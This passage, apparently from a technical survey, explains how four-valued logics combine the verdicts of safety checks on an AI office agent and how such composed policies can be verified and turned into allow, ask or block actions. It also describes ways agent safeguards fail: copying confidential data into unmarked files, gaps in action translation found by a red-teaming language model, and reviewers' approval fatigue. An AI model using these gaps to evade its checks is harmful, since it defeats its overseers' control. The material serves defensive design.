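Matsuoka (2026), in *On Representability of Multiple-Valued Functions by Linear Lambda Terms*, uses another definition, for four inputs. If any input is a conflict, so is the result. Otherwise, three or more grants give a grant, three or more silences give no opinion, and any other combination gives a deny. Request A has two grants and two silences, so this rule denies it, even though no check denied it. If only the partner rule had granted the email, the three silences would have given no opinion, so the second grant changes the result from no opinion to deny. Matsuoka chose the function as an exercise in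 representing four-valued functions and doesn't recommend it for security, but a developer who asks for "a majority vote" without giving a formula could get something similar.

Hernandez (2012), in *Globally reasoning about localised security policies in distributed systems*, pools the policies at the two ends of a data transfer and states that Belnap's logic can't express voting. Bruns and Huth's formula is a counterexample for a fixed number of checks, but it gets long. A majority of nine checks is five, and there are 126 ways to choose five out of nine, so the full formula has 126 groups. A program can avoid this by counting the two kinds of evidence separately.

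Majority voting requires more memory than the other rules. As Ni and colleagues explain, a program can apply deny-overrides to two verdicts, then combine the result with the third, discarding each verdict as it goes. To find a majority, it has to keep a tally, because "no opinion so far" could mean that nobody has voted or that there is one vote on each side.

### Why SPL's operators look strange

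SPL, an access-control language from 2001, has three values (grant, deny and no opinion) and operators called AND and OR. If one policy returns no opinion, both operators return the other policy's value. If one policy grants and the other denies, AND returns deny and OR returns grant.

These operators don't match the usual three-valued logic. In that logic, "false or unknown" is unknown because the unknown part might turn out to be true, but in SPL, deny OR no opinion is deny. If the policy with no opinion then starts to grant, the result changes from deny to grant, so new evidence in an input removes evidence from the output.

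Bruns and Huth translate both operators into PBel:

p AND q = (p ⊕ q)[⊤ ↦ f]

p OR q = (p ⊕ q)[⊤ ↦ t]

SPL's AND is deny-overrides, and its OR is permit-overrides. Both pool two verdicts on one request and differ only in how they handle a conflict. They seem odd only because their names suggest operators that join two separate statements.

*PTaCL* explains why these two operators recur across policy languages. Suppose an operator ignores "no opinion", returns the same verdict when both inputs agree, and doesn't depend on their order. These requirements settle every entry in its table except grant combined with deny. In a three-valued language, setting that entry to grant gives SPL's OR, and setting it to deny gives SPL's AND. The only other choice is "no opinion", which hides the disagreement. PBel can also return "conflict" and let a handler decide later. The two libraries needed this delay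 because each had turned "no opinion" into a denial before the city combined their policies.

The fourth value also helps with a rule that XACML calls "only one applicable", under which at most one policy may cover a request. Bruns and Huth's version returns a conflict if two policies apply, even if both grant. Tsankov and colleagues define a version that returns no opinion instead. Neither version would send request A, which two checks grant. But suppose three checks grant an email and a program applies the rule to them in sequence. With the second version, the first two grants combine into no opinion, so the rule treats the third check as the only applicable policy and grants the email. With Bruns and Huth's version, the first two grants produce a conflict, which a third verdict can't remove.

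### What PTaCL, D-algebra and BelLog do differently

Crampton and Williams list PTaCL's decisions as allow, deny and not applicable. PBel has these three plus conflict. PTaCL uses one small language for targets, which describe the requests a policy covers, and another for combining decisions. It differs from SPL mainly in its basic "and" operator, which returns not applicable when it combines allow with not applicable.

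*PTaCL* justifies this by treating "not applicable" as potentially dangerous, since a user may have hidden an attribute that would have led to a denial. If an attacker gets the office agent to copy a confidential file into an unmarked one, pooling allows the email because the partner rule grants it and the confidentiality rule doesn't apply. PTaCL's "and" gives "not applicable" instead, and a final step that allows only a clear grant blocks the email. *PTaCL* proves that, for suitably restricted targets and operators, a user who gets a grant with some attributes hidden would also have got it with all of them visible.

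The drawback is that request A fails too, because its confidentiality rule also returns no decision. To send A, the developer would have to leave out the payment rule and make every relevant check grant explicitly, for example by having the confidentiality rule grant any file labeled "public". PTaCL can also express operators that ignore missing decisions, but a developer who uses them gives up this protection.

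D-algebra, the system of Ni and colleagues, mainly deals with failed checks. Its values are the eight sets that can be formed from the decisions permit, deny and not applicable. As in the language of Crampton and Williams, a set lists the decisions that were still possible, so {permit, deny} means uncertainty rather than conflict.

Besides union and complement, D-algebra has a test for whether two decisions are equal. With this test, one can write a formula for any table of results by building one piece for each cell and joining the pieces. For two policies that means 64 pieces, although a person can usually find a shorter formula. The formula for "first applicable" still has thirteen parts, while in PBel it is just p > q. The comparison is somewhat unfair to D-algebra, because its formula also covers policies that failed to run. D-algebra can also represent decisions as fractions and add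 them, so two permits count for more than one, which suits majority votes. Bruns and Huth object that D-algebra gives little guidance on which values to use or how they relate.

BelLog, the language of Tsankov and colleagues, adds delegation, in which one authority accepts the statements of another. It extends Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules about them, with Belnap's four values. Suppose the legal department lets account managers add partners to the list. In BelLog's notation, where the name after @ is whoever makes the statement, the rule is

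`partner(R)@legal ← manager(M)@legal, partner(R)@M`

Legal accepts R as a partner if someone whom legal recognises as a manager has declared R to be one. A second rule can let managers appoint deputies with the same authority:

`manager(N)@legal ← manager(M)@legal, deputy(N)@M`

Because the rule refers to itself, deputies can appoint further deputies in a chain of any length. A PBel formula has a fixed size and can't cover such a chain, but a developer could use another program to work out who counts as a partner and supply the answer to PBel as a condition. Legal can also add "and M is not on the list of revoked managers". Tsankov and colleagues advise care with such negative conditions, because somebody who can withhold the information about the revocation keeps the authority.

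A BelLog rule can also combine policies from a group whose members aren't known when the rule is written. For example, one rule can pool the verdicts of all current project leaders by counting everyone else's verdict as no opinion, which pooling ignores. An office agent could pool all registered checks the same way, so a team adding a check would only have to register it.

The pooling has to be explicit, though, because when several BelLog rules define the same verdict, the language joins them with ∨ by default, as logic programs normally do. Tsankov and colleagues give a two-rule program that returns a grant even though one rule returns a conflict and the other returns no opinion.

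## What can be proved about a composed policy before it runs?

The office agent's formulas gave sensible answers on three emails, but the agent will have to handle many others. Because a composed policy is a formula, a developer can often prove how it behaves on every possible request before the agent sends anything. Some of these results are true of an operator no matter which checks it combines. Others are specific to one policy, and a program can work them out.

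### What each operator guarantees

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi examine how policies behave when the policies themselves grow, as well as when requests gain information. The next table shows whether four ways of combining checks have the properties a designer might want.

| Property | ∧ | ⊕ | Deny-overrides | Priority (>) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the checks doesn't matter | yes | yes | yes | no |
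| The grouping of the checks doesn't matter | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicates are harmless | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Making one check more permissive never makes the result stricter (monotone in the truth order) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| More evidence from one check never removes evidence from the result (monotone in the knowledge order) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Adding a check never permits more | yes | no | no | no |
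| A denial survives any added check | yes | no | yes | only if the new check goes last |

"Adding a check never permits more" means that the verdict with the new check never ranks above the old verdict in the truth order. The operator ∧ has this property because x ∧ y, by definition, ranks at or below x.

Under pooling, adding a safety check can let the agent do more. If the company adds a check that recognises the recipient of request B as a new customer, the pooled verdict rises from no opinion to grant, because the new check fills a gap. Deny-overrides and priority give the same result. This is often what the company wants, but a developer who wants to rule it out can allow the new check only to deny or abstain.

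Deny-overrides offers a weaker guarantee, that no added check can undo a denial. Under pooling, a new grant turns a denial into a conflict, although the evidence for denying remains. Under priority, a new check at the front of the list can override every denial that comes after it.

Monotonicity in the knowledge order matters when some checks are slow. Suppose a program computes a provisional verdict by counting unfinished checks as no opinion. Under pooling, later results can't remove evidence already found, so a provisional conflict is final, but a provisional grant can still become a conflict if a later check objects. Under deny-overrides, that objection would also erase the evidence for granting.

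All four operators are monotone in the truth order, but some common rules aren't. Bruns and Huth's version of "only one applicable" returns a conflict when two checks grant, so relaxing a check from abstaining to granting can stop an email.

### When grouping changes the result

It is easy to write an operator that depends on grouping. Suppose a developer decides that a grant and a denial should cancel out, and combines each pair of verdicts with (p ⊕ q)[⊤ ↦ ⊥]. Three checks return grant, deny and deny. The result depends on which pair the program combines first:

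(grant, deny), deny → no opinion, deny → deny

grant, (deny, deny) → grant, deny → no opinion

Swapping two checks doesn't change the operator's result, but with three checks the order can matter, and some orders can let a confidential file out. Suppose the leak score on request C is 0.1, so the classifier grants. If the program first combines the confidentiality rule's denial with the partner rule's grant, they cancel to no opinion. The program then adds the classifier's grant and sends the email. If it combines the two grants first, the later denial cancels them and the result is no opinion.

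Cancelling a conflict deletes the evidence on both sides, so the next check can decide the matter alone. Deny-overrides also settles conflicts early, but it keeps the objection, and no later check can remove it. Pooling keeps the evidence on both sides. With either deny-overrides or pooling, the result doesn't depend on how the checks are grouped.

### Can every rule be written as a formula?

A table of results for two checks has 16 rows, one for each pair of verdicts. The result in each row can be any of the four verdicts, so there are 4¹⁶ possible tables, or about 4.3 billion. A language is functionally complete if it can express every such table, for any number of checks.

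Bruns and Huth use a result by Arieli and Avron to show that PBel is functionally complete. According to Crampton and Williams, XACML is not functionally complete, so a policy writer may only be able to approximate the intended policy. XACML lets policy writers define their own combining methods, but adding one doesn't guarantee that the language can express the next rule they need.

Even in a functionally complete language, a policy can only distinguish requests using the conditions its author supplies. If a policy tests whether the recipient is a partner and whether the file is marked confidential, there are four kinds of request. A PBel policy can assign any of the four verdicts to each kind, so there are 256 possible policies. But none of them can give different verdicts to two requests of the same kind, such as an unmarked press release and an unmarked payroll file going to the same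 partner.

Functional completeness guarantees that a formula exists, but not that it is easy to find. Ordinary logic has a standard recipe for building one from a truth table. Each row that should come out true becomes an AND of conditions, some of them negated, and OR joins the rows into what logicians call a normal form. A language is canonically complete if a recipe like this works for every table.

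With four values, agreement (⊗) can take the place of AND and pooling (⊕) the place of OR. Take the row "if the partner rule grants and the confidentiality rule denies, return conflict". It needs two functions with one input each:

- The first returns conflict if the partner rule grants, and otherwise no opinion.
- The second returns conflict if the confidentiality rule denies, and otherwise no opinion.

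On request C, both functions return conflict, so their agreement is conflict. If either rule returns something else on a request, at least one function returns no opinion, so the row does too. Pooling all the rows gives the complete table.

Crampton and Williams prove that not every policy table has a normal form in PBel. Some rows need a function that turns no opinion into something else, such as "deny if the check returns no opinion, and otherwise return no opinion". A normal form in PBel may use only ¬, ⊗ and ⊕, and each of these returns no opinion when all its inputs are no opinion. PBel can still express these rows, but only with more complicated formulas that aren't in normal form. It is therefore functionally complete but not canonically complete.

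The repair adds three one-input operators. Each swaps "no opinion" with one of the other verdicts and leaves the remaining two unchanged. Chaining these swaps can produce any of the 24 rearrangements of the four verdicts, and the agreement of three rearrangements gives the missing function.

| Check returns | Rearrangement 1 | Rearrangement 2 | Rearrangement 3 | Agreement of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
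| no opinion | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| deny | no opinion | grant | conflict | no opinion |
| grant | grant | no opinion | grant | no opinion |
| conflict | conflict | conflict | no opinion | no opinion |

All three rearrangements turn no opinion into deny, so their agreement is deny. For each of the other inputs, one rearrangement gives no opinion, which is enough to make the agreement no opinion.

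Crampton and Williams then reduce the language to three operators: agreement, conflation, and an operator that moves every verdict one step along a cycle from no opinion to deny, to grant, to conflict, and back to no opinion. This third operator turns denials into grants, so nobody should write such formulas by hand. Instead, the policy author fills in a table of the desired verdicts, and a Python program of just under 150 lines produces the formula. Any row the policy author leaves out gives no opinion.

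This works best for combining a few policies at a time, because a table for four checks has 256 rows and one for ten has more than a million. Crampton and Williams proposed to test whether policy authors make fewer mistakes with tables than with XACML's combining methods, but their paper includes no such test.

### Finding gaps and conflicts

A developer who has written a policy will want to know which requests it leaves undecided and which cause a conflict. Bruns and Huth reduce this question to ordinary true-or-false logic. For each policy p, they construct two formulas, written here as for(p) and against(p). The first is true exactly when the policy's verdict contains evidence for permitting the request, and the second is true exactly when it contains evidence against.

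| Policy | for | against |
|---|---|---|
| t if c | c | false |
| f if c | false | c |
| p ⊕ q | for(p) or for(q) | against(p) or against(q) |
| p ∧ q | for(p) and for(q) | against(p) or against(q) |
| p > q | for(p), or else for(q) without against(p) | against(p), or else against(q) without for(p) |
| p[⊤ ↦ f] | for(p) and not against(p) | against(p) |

A policy is gap-free if "for(p) or against(p)" is true on every request. It is conflict-free if "for(p) and against(p)" is never true. Logicians call a formula valid if it is true in every case, so checking either property is a test of validity.

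Let P mean that the recipient is a partner, and K that the file is marked confidential. The partner rule is "t if P" and the confidentiality rule is "f if K". The table shows four ways to combine them.

| Policy | for | against | Gaps | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner ⊕ Conf | P | K | neither P nor K | P and K |
| (Partner ⊕ Conf)[⊤ ↦ f] | P and not K | K | neither P nor K | none |
| Conf > Partner | P and not K | K | neither P nor K | none |
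| Partner ∧ Conf | never | K | not K | none |

For the pooled policy, "P or K" is false for request B, where an unmarked file goes to someone who isn't a partner. The formula "P and K" is true for request C, where a confidential file goes to a partner. A program that tests validity would return these two requests as counterexamples, so the developer can see what went wrong.

The table also shows that Deny-overrides and Conf > Partner have the same "for" and the same "against", so they are the same policy for these two rules. Partner ∧ Conf never grants anything, because the confidentiality rule can only deny or abstain.

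The three ways of settling conflicts (pooling, deny-overrides and priority) all return no opinion exactly when every check does, so a developer has to handle that case separately.

### Assumptions, classifiers and changes

Tested on its own, the leak classifier appears to have a conflict, because a program that treats its two conditions as unrelated allows for a score that is both below 0.2 and above 0.8. The developer can add the assumption that these conditions exclude each other, and the program then tests whether the assumption implies the property. However, a false assumption can hide a real conflict. If the developer assumed that nobody sends confidential files to partners, the analysis would no longer show the conflict on request C, but it could still occur in the company's email.

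The method also works for a classifier whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Bruns and Huth allow a policy to contain unknown parts, with one true-or-false variable for "this part has evidence for" and another for "this part has evidence against". Take the policy

Conf > (Partner ⊕ Pay ⊕ Leak).

The policy's "for" formula is "not K, and one of the other checks has evidence for", so it can never grant access to a file marked confidential, whatever the classifier returns, even if an attacker has complete control over the classifier.

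A developer can compare two versions of a policy in the same way. Policy q is at least as permissive as p on every request if for(p) implies for(q) and against(q) implies against(p). Suppose the company pools its checks and then replaces Conf with Conf′, which ignores confidentiality marks when the recipient has signed a non-disclosure agreement. The test shows that the new policy is at least as permissive as the old one. The reverse test fails, and its counterexample is a confidential file sent to someone who has signed an agreement. The company intended to allow this, but if the program also finds a counterexample where the recipient hasn't signed one, somebody has made a mistake.

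### How hard the proofs are

A program can show that a policy can produce a conflict by finding one request that causes it, which anyone can verify quickly. The program has to rule out every combination of conditions to show that no conflict is possible. With 30 conditions there are about a billion combinations, and each further condition doubles the number.

Bruns and Huth prove that answering such questions is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof, here a counterexample. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in the class. Nobody knows a method that answers all such questions quickly. Developers can use SAT solvers, which search for a counterexample and skip large groups of combinations at once, but some policies may still take too long to check.

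A developer can avoid the search by writing the policy in a restricted language. Bruns and Huth define three such languages within PBel. One contains only conflict-free policies, one only gap-free policies, and one only conclusive policies, which always return grant or deny. A program can check whether a policy belongs to one of them by reading it once.

The conflict-free language, for example, allows ∧, ∨ and priority between conflict-free policies. It allows pooling only inside a wrapper that removes conflicts, such as (p ⊕ q)[⊤ ↦ f]. The leak classifier as originally written is outside the language because it pools a grant with a denial. Rewriting it as (f if the score is above 0.8) > (t if the score is below 0.2) puts it in the language without changing its verdicts. Such a rewrite always exists, because Bruns and Huth prove that each restricted language can express every table that doesn't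 use the forbidden verdicts.

The restriction can also hide mistakes. A policy written with priority never conflicts, so its author may not notice that two of its rules disagree. Temporarily replacing > with ⊕ is a useful check because it can reveal such disagreements as conflicts.

### A university firewall

Bruns and Huth apply all this to the firewall policy of a computing department at the University of Alberta. A firewall decides which packets of data may enter or leave a network. The policy is a priority list of six rules:

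1. Grant valid outgoing packets.
2. Grant valid incoming packets that are related to earlier outgoing ones.
3. Grant incoming connections for remote login.
4. Grant some kinds of incoming diagnostic message.
5. Grant incoming packets from trusted machines.
6. Deny all incoming packets.

The list can't produce a conflict because it combines rules only by priority. If pooling replaced priority, rules 5 and 6 would conflict on an incoming packet from a trusted machine. That conflict is intended, since rule 6 is meant to cover whatever the earlier rules don't grant.

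The policy has a gap. Rule 1 covers only valid outgoing packets and the other five cover only incoming ones, so no rule applies to an invalid outgoing packet. Bruns and Huth show that the gap disappears if one assumes that all outgoing packets are valid. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on the network, because a faulty or infected machine could send invalid packets. Such an assumption is safest when another part of the system enforces it.

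### Proofs that a computer has verified

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. Kato used it to verify that the order, grouping and duplication of inputs don't affect the result of ∧ in the four-valued model of strategic conflicts. With only four values, this means checking every case, 64 of them for grouping. Kato also proved that a single denial among any finite number of inputs makes the result a denial.

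The Lean formalisation also uncovered an error. Kato had required that any rule for turning four-valued verdicts into yes or no never change a yes to a no as evidence grows. A cautious rule that accepts only a clear grant breaks this requirement, because adding an objection to a grant increases the evidence but produces a conflict, which the rule rejects. Kato now requires these rules to be monotone in the truth order instead. The model's main safety theorem, that players who stay within an approved set of states can't reach a catastrophic one, has so far been proved only on paper.

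Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, apply Lean to agents that run commands on a computer. Each rule in their system, Tether, returns allow, deny or no decision. The system combines the rules with deny-overrides and uses a default when no rule applies. They proved that these results hold for every policy written in Tether's language:

- Adding rules never undoes a rule's denial.
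- Changing the order of the rules changes nothing.
- If a policy is marked as required, no other rule can override its denial.
- A denied action leaves the system's security records unchanged.

The default determines whether a new rule can make the policy more permissive. If the default is deny, a new rule can grant a request that no existing rule covers, as happened with request B. If the default is allow, an action already goes ahead unless a rule denies it, so a new rule can only make the policy stricter. Tether's test policy defaults to allow, so new rules can't loosen it, but it also permits actions that nobody foresaw.

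Bruns and Huth's method covers one request at a time, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. In an example by Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and then uploads the report again with the same command. Tether labels each file and passes the label on when data moves, so it allows the first upload and denies the second. The office agent could use such labels against an attacker who copies confidential text into an unmarked file.

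Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a test policy with 24 rules. For example, data labelled secret never reaches an outside computer, and an agent that has seen untrusted data can't gain administrator rights. The proofs cover sequences of actions of any length because they show that each permitted action preserves the property. A language model writes the proofs, but the proof checker Lean verifies them, so a mistake by the model can't cause a false claim to be accepted. The formal tools for Cedar, an access-control language, and OpenShell, an agent sandbox, reason only about single actions.

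### What the proofs leave out

These proofs show what follows from the checks' verdicts, but not whether the verdicts are right. Conf > (Partner ⊕ Pay ⊕ Leak) provably never grants a marked file, but the proof doesn't cover a confidential file that nobody marked. Tether's guarantees also depend on someone labelling the sensitive files.

The formula may also differ from the policy people meant to write. The university's firewall policy allows four types of diagnostic message, numbered 0, 3, 8 and 11, but the version Bruns and Huth analyse lists only 0, 3 and 8. Rule 6 therefore denies type 11 messages unless another rule has already allowed them. Tests for gaps and conflicts can't detect this omission, because the policy still gives every type 11 message a single clear verdict.

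A policy can also be useless even if it satisfies every safety property. For example, a policy that denies everything would meet all seven of Tether's safety properties. Developers should therefore prove that ordinary requests succeed. Under deny-overrides, for instance, the office agent always grants an email if the recipient is a partner, the file is unmarked and the leak score is at most 0.8.

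Finally, a policy can control only the actions that reach it in a form it recognises. Tether runs each command in an isolated copy of the file system, records the command's low-level operations, and translates these into actions such as "copy" or "upload". The proofs start from the translated actions. If the translation misses a copy, the label doesn't follow the data, so even a correct policy allows the upload.

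Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random sequences of file operations and comparing the recorded actions with the true ones. They also had a language model attack the system on ten tasks. Early versions missed some ways of moving data, such as hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions, the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0%. These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the translation is always correct.

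Some harmful actions involve no forbidden operation. An agent that is allowed to edit a program can insert malicious code, and at the file level this looks the same as an honest edit. Sistla and colleagues found that, of the recorded agent runs that were outside Tether's scope but could be replayed, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in another could be judged only by reading the content. Stopping such actions requires a check that reads the code, and its verdicts will sometimes be wrong.

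## How should the combined verdict become an action?

The office agent's pooled policy returns a grant for request A, no opinion for request B and a conflict for request C. But the agent must either send each email or hold it back. The final step is a resolution rule, which turns the verdict into an action. A grant becomes "allow" and a denial becomes "block", so the developer only has to choose an action for no opinion and one for conflict. Each can become "allow", "block" or "ask", where "ask" means that the agent waits for a person to decide.

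### The nine rules

Three choices for no opinion and three for conflict give nine rules.

| No opinion | Conflict | Reasonable if |
|---|---|---|
| block | block | the checks already grant nearly all useful actions, and harm costs far more than lost work |
| block | ask | unfamiliar actions are often attacks, while most conflicts are false alarms |
| block | allow | the checks that grant have authority over those that object |
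| ask | block | unfamiliar actions are mostly harmless, and objections are mostly right |
| ask | ask | a careful reviewer has time for both, and blocking is expensive |
| ask | allow | grants have authority over objections, and a person can supply a missing grant |
| allow | block | the checks object to nearly everything harmful |
| allow | ask | the same holds, but many objections are false alarms |
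| allow | allow | harm is small or easy to undo |

The first rule is PBel's "deny when in doubt" and the last is "grant when in doubt". The three rules that allow an action when the checks conflict are hard to justify unless somebody has decided that a grant outranks an objection. Writing that decision into the policy with permit-overrides is clearer, because the log then won't record a conflict the company has already settled.

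The truth order doesn't narrow the choice, because under all nine rules a more permissive verdict never leads to a stricter action.

### Why new evidence must be able to overturn a default

The knowledge order is more restrictive. Suppose a resolution rule r yields only allow or block. In the knowledge order, these two are related in the same way as grant and deny, since each is a definite decision and neither contains the other. Could r be monotone, meaning that more evidence never reverses a decision?

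Only if it ignores the verdict. No opinion ranks below every verdict x, so a monotone rule must satisfy

r(no opinion) ≤k r(x) for every x.

Since neither allow nor block ranks below the other, this holds only when r(x) and r(no opinion) are the same action. The rule therefore assigns the same action to every verdict, so the agent either sends every email or sends none.

Adding "ask" solves the problem for no opinion but not for conflict. If asking counts as having no decision yet, it ranks below both allow and block, so new evidence can move the action from ask to either one without reversing a decision. But conflict ranks above both grant and deny, so its action would have to rank at or above both allow and block, and no action does. All nine rules therefore sometimes reverse a decision.

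Suppose the agent blocks request B by default, and head office then recognises the recipient as a new customer. The verdict becomes a grant, and the agent can still send the email. If the agent had allowed B by default and head office then found that the recipient works for a competitor, the email would already have been sent. Ferrando points out that a late verdict can still lead to an escalation or a compensating step, but it can't prevent an effect that has already occurred.

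The software should therefore keep the four-valued verdict while checks are still running and apply the resolution rule once, just before the tool runs. If it applies the rule earlier and passes the result on as a verdict, later steps will treat a default as evidence, as the city did with its two libraries.

A deadline keeps a slow check from delaying the email forever. After the deadline, the program can apply the resolution rule to every verdict that is still possible. If they all lead to the same action, the program can take that action without the missing check. If the confidentiality rule can't read the mark on request C, the verdict could be grant or conflict. A resolution rule that blocks conflicts would allow the email in the first case and block it in the second, so the program should try the file server again or ask someone.

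A person's answer also needs a place in the formula. Pooling it with the other verdicts would leave the conflict on request C in place, and the agent would have to ask again, so the answer has to replace the verdict. For a rule that asks on no opinion and blocks on conflict, the PBel formula is

Pool[⊤ ↦ f][⊥ ↦ Person]↓.

The arrow at the end marks the fallback for when nobody replies. Any rule that includes "ask" needs one, because the person may be asleep or in a meeting.

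### What each action costs

A developer can choose among the nine rules by comparing their expected costs. In this invented example, a harmful email costs the company 1,000, blocking a good email costs 20, and a review costs 2. Reviewers approve all good emails but miss 10% of the harmful ones. The probability p that an email is harmful is 1% when the checks have no opinion and 30% when they conflict.

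| Action | Expected cost | No opinion (p = 1%) | Conflict (p = 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| allow | 1000p | 10 | 300 |
| ask | 2 + 0.1 × 1000p | **3** | 32 |
| block | 20(1 − p) | 19.8 | **14** |

Asking a reviewer has the lowest expected loss for request B, and blocking has the lowest for request C. A reviewer who misses one harmful email in ten is good enough when harm is rare. When nearly a third of the emails are harmful, those misses cause a greater loss than blocking the good emails would. A program that merges no opinion and conflict into a single "unsure" has to treat both the same way, so it chooses the worse action for one of them.

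With these figures, allowing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.22%, asking between 0.22% and 15%, and blocking above 15%. The order is always the same because, as p rises, the expected loss from allowing grows fastest, the loss from asking grows more slowly, and the loss from blocking falls. So if a conflict is more likely to involve harm than no opinion is, and the other losses are equal, the best action on a conflict is never more lenient than the best action on no opinion. That rules out three of the nine rules, written here with the action on no opinion first: block and ask, block and allow, and ask and allow.

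The costs differ between companies and between tools. The next table changes one figure at a time and lists the costs of allowing, asking and blocking in that order.

| Changed figure | No opinion | Cheapest | Conflict | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10, 3, 19.8 | ask | 300, 32, 14 | block |
| harm costs 100 | 1, 2.1, 19.8 | allow | 30, 5, 14 | ask |
| a blocked good email costs 200 | 10, 3, 198 | ask | 300, 32, 140 | ask |
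| a blocked good email costs 2 | 10, 3, 1.98 | block | 300, 32, 1.4 | block |
| a review costs 10 | 10, 11, 19.8 | allow | 300, 40, 14 | block |
| reviewers miss 86% of harm | 10, 10.6, 19.8 | allow | 300, 260, 14 | block |

Each of five of the nine rules has the lowest loss in at least one case in this table, so using a single rule for everything an agent does is a compromise. An agent should use different rules for saving a draft and paying an invoice.

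The chance of harm, p, matters as much as the losses assigned to each outcome. A developer can estimate p for each verdict by having people label a sample of past actions, but such a sample mostly reflects ordinary work. An attacker who knows which actions no check covers will choose one of those, and if p for "no opinion" rises above 15%, blocking has the lowest expected loss for that verdict too.

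*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) uses a similar calculation for a robot that can repair a fault itself or first ask a person about it. In its example, a robot that diagnoses faults correctly 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The accuracy below which the robot should ask is 82% if the penalty for asking is 1, 59% if it is 3, and 24% if it is 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask. Because the threshold applies to the robot's own accuracy, a weak robot should ask even about a fault that a better one could diagnose alone.

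### How carefully people answer

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command 86% of the time, which is the miss rate used in the last row of the cost table. At that rate, asking has the lowest expected loss only when p is between about 1.5% and 2%. After fifty or more prompts, the testers' miss rate was higher, and at that rate asking never has the lowest expected loss.

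Other people do better, at least in a short session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading the user's private messages. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these seven and refused about 6% of the actions the task required. With those error rates, the loss from asking about request B is 7.2 instead of 3, which is still less than the loss from allowing it. Some of the seven were mild, though. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have wanted it to.

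Approval rates alone are harder to interpret. The approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is 97%, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier figures, but a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one request in a hundred were harmful.

Developers' own accounts are more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners who use AI agents, 107 of whom answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% said they adjust to the risk by looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

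Developers who are careful in general don't seem much less likely to approve agent actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they did this for seven kinds of action. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one kind, as did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are correlations in a survey, but they give little reason to expect that warning people will make them read approval prompts.

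Scrutiny can also decline over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Reviewing code also takes much more thought than answering a permission prompt, so these figures don't apply directly to permission prompts.

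If a developer chooses "ask" for every doubtful case, users may tire of the questions and switch to allowing everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

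Asking less often doesn't necessarily make people more careful either. One group in Yan's study first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Part of the difference may be due to selection, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't get prompts about it.

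### Asking better questions

The invented review cost of 2 covers only the reviewer's time on one question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a person's attention as a resource shared by several agents, so each answer delays the other tasks waiting for that person. It recommends that agents search more and ask less when the person is busy, keep working on other things after they ask, and withdraw questions they have since resolved themselves. The frequency of questions is then a poor measure of the burden on the person, because a question that the agent can withdraw adds little to it.

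The four values also help with wording questions. Request B needs a fact, so the prompt can be "No rule covers this address. Do you know the recipient?" Request C needs a decision about two rules, so the prompt can be "The recipient is a partner, but the file is confidential. May it go out?" The employee who started the task can probably answer the first question. Someone with authority over the confidentiality rule should answer the second, since the employee has an interest in getting the email sent.

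Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone, and that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. They also suggest letting users reject either one action or the whole approach. If the employee rejects request C, they should be able to tell the agent whether to choose another file or stop trying to send anything.

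### Alternatives to asking

Often the agent can look up the missing fact itself. Suppose the conflict on request C depends on whether the partner has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and each lookup adds a loss of 1. In this invented example, 60% of such partners have signed, and emails to them are harmless. Three quarters of the emails to the other 40% are harmful, which gives the same 30% overall. The agent can allow emails to partners who have signed, with no loss, and block the rest, with an expected loss of 5 each. Including the lookup, the average loss is 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 3, compared with 14 for blocking every conflict.

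The confidentiality rule's condition has to include the lookup's result, as in the narrower rule Conf′, because adding a fifth check couldn't remove the objection.

The agent can also try the action in a way that can be undone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that does this for shell commands, the text instructions that coding agents use to operate a computer. Caper saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there, and records which files it changed and which connections it attempted. A separate language model compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

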